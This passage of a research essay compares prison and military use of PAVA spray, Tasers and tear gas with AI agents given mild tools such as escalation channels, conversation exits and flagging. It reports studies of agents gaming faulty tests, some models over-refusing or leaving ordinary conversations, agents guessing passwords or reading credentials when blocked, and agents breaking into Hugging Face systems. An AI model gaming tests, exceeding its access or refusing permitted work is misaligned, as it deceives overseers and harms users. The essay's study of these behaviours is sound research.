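|---|---|---|
| Violence between prisoners | 4 | 10 |
| Assault on staff | 5 | 13 |
| Aggressive refusal to comply | 2 | 5 |
| Passive refusal to comply | 5 | 3 |
| Self-harm | 1 | 1 |
| Other | 0 | 1 |

Nearly two-thirds of these incidents involved violence, and in those PAVA could have replaced a baton or a dangerous struggle. The eight passive refusals involved no threat or aggression, so officers probably used PAVA instead of a hold or more talking.

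People who reviewed the same 50 cases disagreed widely about how many fell outside the policy. Members of the project board put the number between 2 and 11, while Peter Dawson, the director of the Prison Reform Trust and a former prison governor, put it at 32. Dawson worked from short summaries, and his organisation opposed giving officers PAVA, but the board was judging its own project. Even the board's range suggests that its members didn't agree on what the spray was for.

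Many officers thought PAVA was less harmful than "control and restraint" (C&R), the prison service's system of physical holds. Some called it "C&R in a can". As with the RCMP's Tasers, that belief gives officers a reason to use the weapon before a hold, even if written guidance makes it a last resort.

The evaluators concluded that officers used PAVA where they wouldn't have used a baton, and that a national roll-out would probably increase the number of force incidents. They could not measure total force because the records were too poor. Better records might not have shown whether it changed, because the four prisons recorded 308 uses of force in just the summer before the pilot, and even 50 additional incidents over six months would have been hard to distinguish from normal variation.

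Officers also hid canisters behind their backs, ready to spray, without reporting that they had drawn them. The evaluators changed the training and guidance in response but never learned how common the practice was, so the count of 17 incidents in which officers drew PAVA without spraying is probably too low.

### Whether PAVA reduced violence in the pilot

The evaluators found no clear effect on violence. The table uses their published assault rates to show how much the average rate per 1,000 prisoners changed from the same months a year earlier.

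| | Year before the pilot | Pilot period |
|---|---|---|
| Assaults on prisoners, PAVA prisons | +12% | +17% |
| Assaults on prisoners, comparison prisons | +33% | +39% |
| Assaults on staff, PAVA prisons | +18% | +6% |
| Assaults on staff, comparison prisons | +42% | +51% |

Assaults on prisoners rose more slowly in the PAVA prisons than in the comparison group, but they had done so by almost the same margin the year before. The gap widened for assaults on staff, so PAVA may have protected officers. However, most of the increase in the comparison group came from one prison where the rate doubled, and the evaluators warn that prisons under-reported assaults. The result justifies collecting better data, but with four prisons in each group it is weak evidence that PAVA protects staff.

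The evidence on what happened when officers sprayed someone is also mixed. The evaluators write that PAVA will not affect about 10 percent of people, but 15 of the 46 prisoners sprayed had no immediate symptoms. Some sprays may have missed. Violence increased in 5 of the 33 incidents in which officers sprayed PAVA. Staff said there would have been more injuries without it. This may be true in some cases, but nobody could check it.

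Staff also said PAVA made them feel safer. But staff in most of the comparison prisons reported feeling safer too, and attributed this to body-worn cameras and better contact with prisoners.

### PAVA and Tasers in adult prisons

The government announced a national roll-out of PAVA in October 2018, before publishing the evaluation. It later commissioned a *Use of Force review* because national monitoring was too limited for the planned change, but the review was exploratory and mainly descriptive.

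The most detailed recent figures come from *Use of force in prisons and YOIs* (Davies, 2025), a letter to the prisons minister from the chair of the Independent Monitoring Boards, which inspect prison conditions. In the 27 months to September 2025, the prison that used PAVA most recorded 769 uses per 1,000 prisoners, or about 340 a year. The four pilot prisons had about 27 incidents per 1,000 prisoners a year. The difference is more than tenfold, although the two figures aren't exactly comparable because one incident can include several uses.

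More than a third of all PAVA incidents in adult prisons happened at three prisons. According to Davies, other prisons with similarly high levels of violence didn't use it in the same way, which suggests that use depends on local habits as well as danger. At Isis, one of the three, the monitoring board noted that force had risen faster than violence. This looks like usage creep and is some of the best evidence that PAVA added force instead of only replacing it. But Isis might also have changed its staffing or reporting over the same period. Boards also reported that inexperienced staff treated PAVA as a first resort, and that officers had sprayed prisoners who were trying to harm themselves. These are observers' accounts, with no count of how often either happened.

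Since 2022, prison officers have sprayed PAVA in 68 percent of the cases in which they drew it, almost the same share as in the pilot. Police in England and Wales discharged their Tasers in only 8 percent of the uses they reported. Davies sees the prison figure as a sign that PAVA doesn't work as a deterrent. That may be right, but the figure would also be high if officers were still failing to report the times they drew PAVA without spraying it.

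The government began a trial of Tasers in adult men's prisons in July 2025 and less than two months later announced an expansion that would increase the number of officers with Tasers by up to 2,400 percent. Officers had not used a Taser during the trial, according to Davies. That could mean officers showed restraint, or that nothing serious enough happened in so short a time. Either way, the trial did not show what kinds of force Tasers replace.

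### PAVA in prisons holding children

In April 2025 the government authorised PAVA at Feltham A, Werrington and Wetherby, three young offender institutions for boys as young as 15. In *Use of PAVA in public sector Young Offender Institutions in England* (2025), Mahmood, then justice secretary, cited a decade of increased violence. The Howard League, a penal reform charity, challenged the decision in the High Court and lost in January 2026.

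The case revealed that the Ministry of Justice didn't expect PAVA to reduce overall violence and harm. The Justice Gap's *Decision on PAVA spray use against children* (2026) reports that the judge acknowledged PAVA might cause a "long-term escalation". Officials believed it could still prevent immediate, serious harm. These views are consistent, since a spray can stop a stabbing and still make an institution more violent over several years. But a count of serious injuries prevented would leave out the long-term harm that officials themselves had foreseen.

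The government told the court that use would be "extremely rare". Hyphen (2026), a news outlet, found that staff had already sprayed a tenth of the young people at two of the institutions. Later figures are hard to reconcile:

| Source | Period | What it counted |
|---|---|---|
| Howard League | To the end of March 2026 | 33 children on whom staff drew and used PAVA |
| Beyond the Vote | August 2025 to March 2026 | 20 draws and 12 deployments, in eight incidents |

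The first row comes from the Howard League's *PAVA spray is used disproportionately against Black boys in prison*, which is based on a freedom of information request. The second comes from Beyond the Vote's (2026) summary of a letter to a parliamentary committee. Both could be correct if staff sprayed nearly three children per deployment on average, perhaps in group fights, though in the adult pilot they sprayed an average of 1.4 prisoners per incident. The two sources may also define "used" differently.

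The Howard League found that 18 of the 33 children (55 percent) were Black, although Black children made up about 30 percent of those held at Feltham A and Werrington. The figures don't cover how the children were behaving, so they can't show how much of the disparity came from differences in incidents and how much from staff responses. Officials had warned ministers of this disparity before the decision.

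In August 2026 the government extended the authorisation to 13 August 2027. Richards (2026), the responsible minister, told a parliamentary committee in the letter *Extension of the Use of PAVA (Incapacitant Spray)* that reviews had found one unjustified use and some minor breaches of policy. In a second letter, *Evaluation of PAVA Spray in the Youth Estate*, Richards (2026) told the Howard League that the extra year would provide evidence on PAVA's role in preventing escalation and serious injury.

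Incident reviews can establish whether staff followed the rules, but not what they would have done without PAVA. Staff at one of England's four young offender institutions don't have the spray, and staff at Wetherby had drawn it but not used it by March 2026. The ministry could compare restraints, injuries and assaults across all four, using records that start well before August 2025. With so few institutions, the result would be uncertain but more informative than another year of incident reviews.

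### Riot gas in Vietnam

In the Vietnam War, officials defended tear gas as humane, but it came to help soldiers kill people. The United States disclosed in March 1965 that it was supplying tear gas to South Vietnamese forces for combat. Officials said the forces had used it where guerrillas had mingled with civilians, according to Realtime1960s' *U.S. Admits to Using “Types of Tear Gas” in Vietnam*. A spokesman said other weapons would probably have caused civilian casualties, as Press' *Gas ‘Saving Lives Of Civilians’* (1965) reported. By this account, gas reduced the force used by replacing bombs and bullets.

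*The ‘Real’ Tailwind* describes how the US Pacific command also sought to make gas acceptable. It hoped that South Vietnam would use CS on rioters first, so that the government could then argue that "it cannot be considered immoral for us to use them against our enemy". The mildness of CS in riot control would serve as a justification for using it in combat, where soldiers might follow it with gunfire.

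The early uses of gas provide no evidence that it spared civilians. Time's *The Great Gas Flap* reports that these uses failed because of the wind. In the last one, in January 1965, troops were already trying to drive guerrillas out of trenches, tunnels and caves.

After US forces used tear gas in an operation in October 1965 without a public outcry, the Pentagon allowed its commander in Vietnam to use it in general military operations. Flushing people out of hiding soon became one of its main purposes, according to the history site Bunk. By 1968, newspapers reported that US planes had dropped several tons of CS tear gas on enemy positions before an infantry assault, and that troops routinely used it to drive the enemy into the open before bombing and artillery attacks.

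In these cases the mild weapon assisted severe force instead of replacing it. Whether gas increased the harm depended on what would have happened otherwise. Gas saved lives if it let people surrender from a tunnel into which soldiers would otherwise have thrown grenades, but it helped to kill people if it drove them into artillery fire when they would otherwise have stayed hidden and survived. Press reports and official statements show that troops used gas in both kinds of situation, but they include no count of civilians spared or people killed after leaving cover.

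The earlier formula for weighted force needs another term to cover this. Let *A* be the number of encounters in which a mild tool makes severe force possible against someone who would otherwise have faced no force. Each encounter adds the weights of both tools, so the total rises by *A* × (*t* + *s*). In the invented police department, where the Taser has a weight of 3 and a strike has a weight of 5, each such encounter adds 8 points. Two of them would turn the strict rule's 10-point reduction into a 6-point increase.

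Spray can help staff use other force in prisons too. One officer in the PAVA pilot said the spray had startled a prisoner long enough for staff to grab both his arms and move him back to his cell. That may have been safer than a longer struggle. But data like Chicago's, which classify each incident by its most severe force, would not show cases in which spray made a baton blow easier.

### Measuring the effects of military weapons

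The US military still has little data on what its non-lethal weapons achieve. *How to Effectively Assess the Impact of Non-Lethal Weapons* (Romita Grocholski, Savitz and colleagues, 2022), from the research organisation RAND, sets out a way to measure this. Its "logic model" links what troops do with a weapon to the immediate results, then to wider outcomes and finally to national strategy. The team identified 97 metrics for different parts of the model, according to a RAND brief.

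Romita Grocholski and Savitz (2022) explain in *How to Assess the Impact of Non-Lethal Weapons* that measures designed for lethal weapons don't suit non-lethal ones, because a count of enemies killed or vehicles destroyed can't capture the value of a weapon meant to avoid both. The researchers judged each metric partly by how quickly someone could measure it and how consistently different people would score it, and they tested the approach on invented scenarios. In 2024 the team extended their logic model to cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations in *A Logic Model for Intermediate Force Capabilities*.

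This work is a plan for measurement and provides no field results. The 2022 report recommends using data on the weapons' impact "once those become available". Better metrics would help, but a logic model describes how a weapon is supposed to contribute to a goal, and troops may use the weapon differently, as they did with CS. To find out whether a non-lethal weapon reduces killing, the military would need to compare similar units with and without it. For example, commanders could issue a dazzling laser to some checkpoints and not others, then count warning shots, vehicles stopped and people killed at both.

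## What AI agents do when they are given mild intervention tools

Researchers can run an AI agent through the same task hundreds of times, with and without a particular tool, which they can't do with an arrest. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) makes this comparison for an escalation channel, a mild intervention tool that let agents send a structured report about a faulty task to an independent authority instead of cheating on the task.

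### Faulty tests and a way to report them

Eight models from five developers worked on nine competitive programming problems with faulty tests. For several problems, many answers were correct but the test program accepted only one. For another, a stored answer broke the problem's rules. An agent could write a correct program and still fail. Some agents responded by writing the expected answers into their programs or editing the test files, a form of cheating that researchers call reward hacking.

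Gomez links this behaviour to a real incident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation encountered tasks that were impossible as configured. They looked for ways around them and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's review listed "difficult tasks without a safe exit" as one of four contributing problems.

To use the channel, an agent had to state the type of problem, its assessment, what it had tried and what a human reviewer should do. The reply was always that the report was in a queue for human review and no further attempts were necessary. Some agents had a written policy in their workspace that banned editing tests and hard-coding expected answers. Each model tried each problem five times under every combination of channel and policy, for 360 episodes per combination.

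| | Episodes with cheating | Episodes with a report |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 85 (23.6%) | – |
| Channel only | 54 (15.0%) | 59 (16.4%) |
| Policy only | 35 (9.7%) | – |
| Both | 19 (5.3%) | 95 (26.4%) |

All three reductions in cheating are statistically significant. The policy alone reduced cheating more than the channel alone, and the two together reduced it the most. With both, six of the eight models never cheated, and the other two, both Gemini models, cheated 19 times in total.

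The channel's effect is hard to separate from that of the prompt's wording, which described escalation as "a normal and expected part of responsible operation" and always preferable to gaming the tests. Gomez acknowledges that this wording mixes the option to report with advice to use it. In a fifth condition, agents had no channel or policy document, only a short instruction not to cheat, and they cheated in 16.9 percent of episodes. That is close to the 15.0 percent with the channel alone, so much of the channel's effect on cheating could have come from the accompanying advice.

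### More reports than avoided cheating

The channel alone reduced cheating by 31 episodes, but agents filed 59 reports. Even if every avoided case of cheating became a report, the other 28 reports came from episodes that probably wouldn't have involved cheating. When agents also had the policy, adding the channel reduced cheating by 16 episodes, but agents filed 95 reports, so at least 79 didn't replace cheating.

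The results for individual models make the gap slightly wider still. Each figure below is out of 45 episodes.

| Model | Cheating, policy only | Cheating, policy and channel | Reports, policy and channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 21 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 3 | 0 | 16 |
| Grok 4.5 | 4 | 0 | 19 |
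| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 11 | 24 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14 | 8 | 0 |

Four models never cheated under the policy alone but filed 36 reports once they also had the reporting channel. Gemini 3.5 Flash had six fewer cases of cheating but filed no reports, so reports can't explain its improvement. Chance or the wording of the prompt might explain it. The policy-only prompt prohibited agents from completing a task that conflicted with the policy, while the combined prompt required them to escalate. The remaining three models together had ten fewer cases of cheating and filed 59 reports. By these counts, about 10 of the 95 reports replaced cheating and about 85 were additional. Chance could easily shift these numbers by several episodes, but it is unlikely to account for such a large gap.

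A report is a downward replacement if the agent would otherwise have cheated, and a new use if it would otherwise have kept working without comment. Some of the additional reports may have replaced other mild responses, such as quietly stopping work. They don't seem to have replaced comments about the fault in submitted answers, which agents could always make. Those comments became more common when agents had the reporting channel, partly because its automatic reply invited them.

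The choice of models probably made replacement look more common than it would be elsewhere. Gomez screened 14 models and dropped six that cheated in fewer than 8 percent of episodes. Those models had little cheating for a reporting channel to replace, so almost any report they filed would have been additional. The selection may also have slightly exaggerated the fall in cheating, because some models may have passed the threshold by chance and their screening runs appear to have served as the baseline.

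The results also depend on how cheating is defined. Editing a test file counted even if the agent's program was correct, as it was in 70 of the 95 episodes with an edit. Without those 70, the channel alone reduced cheating from 55 episodes to 38. Adding the channel to the policy reduced cheating only from 17 to 13, while agents still filed 95 reports. The broader definition is defensible because whoever runs the tests needs to know that someone has changed them, and agents disclosed the edit in their submitted answer in only 3 of the 95 episodes with an edit.

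### Correct reports and unmeasured false alarms

The additional reports may have been useful. A model compared each report with a list of known faults and classified 153 of the 154 as naming the real fault. Unlike an unneeded Taser shock, which hurts someone, an accurate report about a faulty test gives the test's owner a chance to fix it, even if the agent would never have cheated.

In the episodes with a channel, a monitoring system that read the agents' reasoning and code comments found the fault 275 times. Accurate reports revealed it in another 73 episodes. The other 80 accurate reports described faults that the monitoring also found, but they could still be useful because a report includes a diagnosis and a recommendation.

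Agents also didn't seem to use reporting as a way of giving up. They solved 50.6 percent of problems with neither intervention and 52.5 percent with both, and the cost per episode barely changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which filed the most reports, filed reports in 24 episodes when it had both interventions, and submitted a correct program in 10 of those episodes.

The experiment can't show how often agents would report faults that don't exist, because Gomez ran the nine problems with sound tests only without the channel. A report had to name the specific fault to count as correct, so vague complaints wouldn't have scored well. But an agent that describes real faults accurately might still object to a sound test. Most tests in ordinary use are presumably sound, so even occasional false alarms could outnumber the correct reports and wear out the people who read them.

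Gomez's paper contains a hint of this. Gomez writes that some of Gemini 3.1 Pro's reports concerned problems with no catalogued fault, and attributes them to a general willingness to flag uncertainty. That is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, where all nine problems have a catalogued fault and all 43 of the model's reports count as accurate. One of the nine faults also had practically no effect on any result, so a report about it could be accurate but not very useful.

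Agents also failed to report many faults they had identified. In 348 of the 720 episodes with a reporting channel, the agent described the actual fault, but it filed an accurate report in only 153 of them. In the other 195, it described the fault in its reasoning or code comments and did not use the channel. For real faults, too few reports may therefore be a bigger problem than too many.

Only two reports came from episodes that also involved cheating. Gomez takes this as evidence that the channel redirects agents from cheating to reporting. The number would also be low if agents reported mainly when they weren't going to cheat. The tool's reply may also have contributed, because it told agents they could stop trying to pass the tests.

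An escalation channel can replace more harmful actions when those actions are common. In an earlier experiment, Gomez gave ten models a scenario in which they could blackmail someone, and harmful actions fell from 38.73 percent of runs to 1.21 percent when an escalation channel was available. Agents did much less harm in the faulty coding problems, especially once they had a policy, so there was less for a channel to replace.

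All of these results come from a narrow set of tasks, nine problems from one benchmark. Without any intervention, cheating ranged from 2.5 percent of episodes on one problem to 77.5 percent on another. Because results on the same problem resemble each other, Gomez estimates that each condition's 360 episodes are equivalent to only about 27 independent ones for drawing conclusions about other problems. The agents also worked alone, so they had no motive to file false reports to eliminate competitors, as misaligned agents did in research by Ye and Steinhardt that Gomez cites.

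### Leaving the conversation

Leaving a conversation is another mild intervention, and unlike a report, it requires no explanation. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025) tested whether models would leave and compared three ways of offering the option.

| Method | How a model leaves | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | It calls a function | It may lose track of the option in a long conversation |
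| Set phrase | It writes a particular word | The word can be hard to remove from what the user sees |
| Direct question | It answers a "well-being check" inserted after its reply | It may misread the question, and the order of the options can affect the answer |

The researchers had three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, continue real conversations between users and ChatGPT models. The three models had about 2 to 32 billion parameters, a rough measure of a model's size. They left the conversation in 0.28 to 32 percent of cases, depending on the model and method.

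Those figures are probably too high. Models left more often when another model had written the earlier replies, which could have inflated the rates up to fourfold. The researchers couldn't fully explain why.

The direct question also produced false exits. In 22 percent of the cases where one model, Qwen2.5-7B, appeared to choose to leave, it had misread the question. If a user had been asking it to translate or reword text, for example, the model sometimes did the same to the well-being check. After allowing for both problems, Ensign and colleagues estimate that models would leave 0.06 to 7 percent of real conversations.

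The kind of exit a model was given affected both how often it left conversations and which ones it left. Changing the wording mostly affected only the rate. The researchers don't think this inconsistency is a reason to dismiss the models' choices, since people's preferences also change with the wording of a question. But a developer can't assume that a model's behaviour with one kind of exit predicts its behaviour with another.

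To compare more models, the researchers wrote 1,630 short prompts based on situations in which models had left. The median exit rate was 1.7 percent for OpenAI models, 2.2 percent for Anthropic models and 3.9 percent for open-weight models. These rates don't estimate how often models would leave in ordinary use, because 1,460 of the prompts were harmful requests.

### Exits without a refusal

The three models that continued real conversations left 0 to 13 percent of them without refusing anything, although a model that already refuses harmful requests may have little need for an exit. That range is probably biased upward, like the other figures from those conversations. On the written prompts, the rate was below 2 percent for most models.

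If the model would otherwise have kept answering, these exits add to the total number of interventions. Models sometimes left for trivial reasons, such as when a user correctly pointed out a mistake, asked for a role-play, wrote in capital letters or discussed writer's block. Ensign and colleagues call this "overbail" and warn that leaving a conversation about a normal bodily function could make the user feel ashamed.

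Leaving instead of refusing looks more like an upward replacement, because a refusal lets the user ask for something else in the same conversation. The study could not detect downward replacement, since it didn't measure any response more drastic than leaving. The researchers speculate that models may be more likely to "act out" in situations that conflict with their preferences. If so, an exit could prevent some bad behaviour, but they didn't test this.

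Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, tended to make refusals less common and exits more common in two Qwen models. Without a jailbreak, the models left without refusing in 0 to 2 percent of cases, but with some jailbreaks the rate reached 34 percent.

Part of that rise is automatic. If a jailbreak stops a model from refusing but not from leaving, exits that used to come with a refusal now count as exits without one, even though the model leaves just as often. But the researchers report that overall exit rates tended to rise too. Giving models a way to leave might therefore stop some harmful requests that they fail to refuse. The models may also have been reacting to the jailbreak's strange text, since ordinary role-play made some models leave as well.

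Choosing one of these exits didn't affect the conversation, and the researchers had told the models that it wouldn't. A model might use a real exit less often if its training has taught it to keep helping the user, or more often if it responds to the prospect of actually leaving.

### Rules for ending conversations and refusing requests

Companies have let deployed chatbots end conversations under very different rules. Microsoft's Bing chatbot could do so in 2023. According to versions of its instructions that users published, it had to stop responding when it was in "confrontation, stress, or tension with the user". Users complained that it ended conversations too often. Ensign and colleagues think the feature was mainly meant to avoid controversial answers.

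Anthropic's rules are much stricter. In August 2025 it announced that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, could end "a rare subset of conversations". It introduced the feature in case the models have interests that matter morally. Ensign and colleagues describe the instructions given to Claude Opus 4:

- It may end a conversation only as a last resort, after many attempts to redirect the user.
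- It must warn the user first.
- It must never do so when someone may be at risk of suicide, self-harm or violence.
- If the user asks it to end the conversation, the user must first confirm that they understand this is permanent.

These instructions should prevent most of the trivial exits in the study, though Ensign and colleagues worry that the phrase "last resort" may also rule out some cases where leaving would be justified. How well the instructions work depends on how closely the model follows them. English prisons also had strict written rules for PAVA spray, but officers still used it on prisoners who were passively refusing to comply.

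A less drastic exit could do less harm when a model uses it by mistake. Auren, a subscription app built on Claude, lets the model choose how long to block a user, with longer blocks for repeated or serious abuse. Ensign and colleagues suggest letting a model decline to answer a message without ending the conversation. The user could then change the subject or calm down.

OpenAI has made a similar change to refusals. Since GPT-5, released in August 2025, it has trained models to help with a risky request as far as they safely can, instead of choosing only between a full answer and a refusal. For example, a model asked about a dangerous chemical might explain how to store it but not how to make a weapon from it.

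Like Tasers, partial answers can raise or lower the overall level of intervention. A partial answer is milder than a refusal, so users get more help when it replaces one. But a model might also give a partial answer where it would once have given a full one, leaving users with less help. Counting refusals alone would capture only the first effect. A better test would give the same requests to models trained with and without the option of partial answers, and compare how much safe, useful information each answer contains.

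### Whether having a tool makes agents use it

An agent might use an intervention tool simply because it has one. Most of the relevant research covers tools that help an agent do its task, such as calculators and search engines. These tools may not encourage overuse to the same degree as intervention tools, but studies show that models often use them when they don't need to.

*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on school-level maths problems that they could usually solve unaided. The models still called a tool an average of 0.93 times per problem. The six most advanced models averaged 0.53 calls, ranging from 0.09 for GLM-4.6 to 0.98 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Average accuracy was also 3 to 14 percentage points lower with tools than without, depending on the group of models. Some of that gap may be due to chance, because the researchers seem to have used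 the same runs to identify the easy problems and to measure accuracy without tools, so lucky correct answers would inflate the score without tools.

Training can encourage this overuse. Zeng and colleagues found that when training rewarded only correct answers, models made more tool calls as training continued, because the reward did not penalize unnecessary calls. When they also rewarded efficient tool use, calls fell by 66.7 percent in a model with 7 billion parameters and 60.7 percent in one with 32 billion, without loss of accuracy. Agents might similarly overuse an escalation channel if training rewarded reports and ignored the time people spent reading them.

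*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. On 750 easy tasks, the smallest model made 864 tool calls and the largest made 1,482, so greater size didn't prevent overuse. Telling models to use tools "only if necessary" had almost no effect. Telling them that tools were expensive reduced calls, but it also made them use tools less on hard tasks that required them.

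The models' internal states contained better information about when a tool was needed than their behaviour suggested. Sun and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from those states, before a model began its answer, whether it needed a tool. Given one task that required a tool and one that didn't, the classifier ranked the first higher 89 to 96 percent of the time. Using these predictions to steer the models cut tool calls by 38 percent and accuracy by only 1.7 percent. A similar classifier might help an agent decide when to report a concern, but training one would require examples of justified and unjustified reports.

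Access to a task tool can also lead a model to break rules. In Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, two older open-weight models were told not to transfer more than $1,000 at a time and not to split larger payments. When given a transfer tool, they broke or tried to break these rules in up to 85 percent of cases, depending on the model and the type of request.

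That comparison exaggerates the tool's effect on the models' judgement. Without it they couldn't transfer money, so a rate of zero was guaranteed. According to the abstract, both models complied perfectly in text, but in the results one of them, Mistral 7B, gave advice that broke the rules in 2 to 18 percent of responses to some types of request. The study still shows that a model's written refusals don't reliably predict what it will do with a tool.

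### Tools that change behaviour without being used

A tool can affect a model even when the model doesn't call it. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked six models 500 general-knowledge questions, such as which planet is closest to the Sun. When they repeated the questions with a tool on the same subject that couldn't supply the answer, the share of correct answers fell from 98.2 to 63.5 percent.

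| Model | Correct without the tool | Correct with the tool | Called the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's accuracy fell by 76 percentage points, though it called the tool in fewer than 8 percent of cases. Even if every call led to a wrong answer, at least 68 points of the fall came from questions on which it never used the tool. In one case, it correctly identified an anemometer when it had no tool, but with a weather tool available, it replied that it could only provide weather information. It seems to have treated the tool as a limit on what it was allowed to answer.

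This result is a little like that of the London trial, where officers used more force on Taser shifts although they hardly ever drew the Taser. But Paturi and colleagues gave the same models the same questions in both conditions, so differences in which officers were working or which calls they took can't explain their result.

A short instruction that tools were optional and didn't limit the model's general knowledge raised the average share of correct answers to 88 percent. But it also reduced how often GPT-OSS 20B used a tool when it needed one, from 94.4 to 72.4 percent.

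Paturi and colleagues tested only one tool per subject and asked each question once per condition. The effect also varied too much between models to support a general rule. Grok 4.1 Fast was unaffected, and GPT-OSS, with 20 billion parameters, did far better than Llama, with 70 billion. Newer models may behave differently.

These findings may not carry over to intervention tools. Developers train agents to finish tasks, which gives agents a reason to overuse a calculator but also to avoid a tool that interrupts the work. In Gomez's experiment, agents with only the reporting channel filed no report in 84 percent of episodes, although every problem was faulty and the prompt encouraged them to report. The channel also didn't stop agents from doing the task, unlike the unneeded tools in Paturi and colleagues' study. Agents solved 53.6 percent of the problems with the channel alone and 50.6 percent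 with neither intervention, though a change of less than about 10 percentage points could have gone undetected.

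## Whether mild tools would make AI agents intervene more overall

An AI agent that sees something wrong with a task can do the work anyway, refuse, or take drastic action, such as sabotaging the work or reporting the user to outside authorities. If its developer also lets it flag concerns to an overseer, the same three flows as in policing apply, with flagging in place of the Taser.

| What the agent would have done without the tool | What a flag then amounts to |
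|---|---|
| Taken drastic action | Downward replacement |
| Refused | Downward replacement, if the work continues |
| Mentioned the concern in its answer | Upward replacement |
| Done the work without comment | New use |

A flag that also stops the work costs the user about as much as a refusal, so swapping one for the other changes little.

The case for a flagging tool is that it passes the decision to someone who knows more. Suppose an agent sorting a company's invoices finds payments that look like fraud. If it refuses to continue, the company loses the agent's help, and if it emails a regulator, an innocent person may face an investigation. If it flags the payments instead, the finance director can explain if they are a legal settlement. If the fraud is real, flagging it to someone who isn't involved could expose it without the agent acting alone.

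Mild tools will probably increase the number of interventions, because agents rarely do anything drastic that a flag could replace, while every ordinary task is an opportunity for a new flag. In Gomez's experiment, at least 79 of the 95 reports that agents filed under a written policy didn't replace cheating, even though every task on which they could file one was faulty and the models were prone to cheat. It is much less clear whether the total also rises when each intervention is weighted by its severity, because a flag may take a minute of someone's time and a false accusation can end a career.

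### What carries over from policing

The finding most likely to carry over to AI agents is that people use an option more when it has fewer drawbacks for them. Ba and Grogger's model of weighing drawbacks doesn't depend on having a human body. For an agent, the drawbacks depend largely on what its training rewarded. Training that rewards only finished tasks discourages flagging problems. According to Gomez, OpenAI has proposed training that rewards agents for identifying broken tasks and stopping safely, which would reduce the drawbacks of flagging. If that training doesn't also penalise false alarms, it could produce something like usage creep.

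Written thresholds for using force would probably restrain AI agents too. RCMP officers shocked far fewer people with Tasers after the force tightened its rules, though publicity may explain part of the fall. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) tested agents that could use either standard tools or a riskier one. Showing them the tools' privileges mostly delayed the risky choice. With Qwen3-8B, the share of runs in which the agent chose the riskier tool early fell by 16.0 percentage points, but the share in which it did so later rose by 12.3. When the agents also had a written instruction, seven of the eight models finished more tasks safely.

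In one scenario, a standard tool failed once because of a temporary error, and the agent immediately switched to the riskier tool. When given only the information, it tried each of the three standard tools once before using the riskier one. When also given the instruction, it retried the first tool, which worked.

Findings that depend on physical danger don't carry over to AI agents. The best-supported benefit of Tasers is fewer injuries to officers, and an agent has no body to injure. The researchers in the London trial attributed the extra force to the weapons effect, in which the sight of a weapon provokes aggression. This has no obvious counterpart for an agent, because its flagging tool isn't on display. Users who know that an agent can report them might behave differently, but they would be reacting to surveillance rather than to the sight of a weapon.

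An AI model that flags too readily can also do more harm than one officer with poor judgement, because a developer may run thousands of copies of the model and all of them will share the fault. A police department employs many people with different habits, so one officer's poor judgement affects only her own encounters.

### Blocked tasks with and without a way to ask for help

*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a direct test. It altered 102 software repair tasks in twelve ways, for example by making the source code read-only. Eight models attempted the tasks with and without a tool that ended the run and sent a ticket to a human, which gave 9,684 matched pairs of runs.

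Some faults were barriers that only outside help could remove. In runs with these faults, agents sometimes guessed administrator passwords, tried to read protected credentials or disabled tests. All of these unsafe requests came after the agent had seen enough to know it was stuck. The tool cut the share of runs with an unsafe request at that stage from 3.89 percent (166 runs) to 0.68 percent (29 runs).

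Agents filed 3,149 tickets about these barriers, roughly 23 for each unsafe run avoided. Most of the other tickets were still useful. Without the tool, about a third of the runs continued until the agent reached its 80-step limit, and the tool reduced the number of such runs by nearly 1,170. The remaining tickets mostly replaced runs that the agent would have ended on its own, often with an honest note that it hadn't verified the work. A ticket is a slightly stronger response than a note, but it was justified in those cases because somebody had to fix the environment.

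Agents sometimes filed tickets prematurely when the fault was temporary. When the agent's working environment failed twice and then recovered, 10 of the 816 runs with the tool (1.2 percent) ended in a ticket and no repair. Nine of those were from GPT-5.6 Terra, which did this in 9 percent of its runs. On tasks without a fault, the tool didn't significantly change any model's success rate, which suggests that agents rarely abandoned work they could have finished. But success rates wouldn't reveal a needless ticket on a task that the agent was going to fail anyway.

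Chen and colleagues, like Gomez, added the tool together with instructions to use it, so the effect of the tool can't be separated from the effect of the instructions. One model they tested, Qwen3-Coder-30B, used the tool to send tickets in only 20 percent of the runs that needed outside help. In a separate test on other tasks, software that reminded the model of the evidence it had collected raised this rate from 16 to 43 percent, with no significant change in the model's success on tasks without faults.

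### A million tasks and a hundred real problems

Most ordinary tasks involve no real problem, so the total harm from a flagging tool depends heavily on how often agents raise false flags. Suppose an agent performs a million tasks, of which 100 involve a real problem, and raises a false flag on 0.5 percent of the rest. Each false flag does 1 unit of harm by taking up someone's attention. The tool also prevents eight wrongful drastic acts, such as reporting an innocent user to the police, each of which would have done 200 units of harm.

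| | False-flag rate of 0.5% | False-flag rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| False flags | About 5,000 | About 1,000 |
| Cost of false flags | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Harm prevented (8 × 200) | 1,600 | 1,600 |
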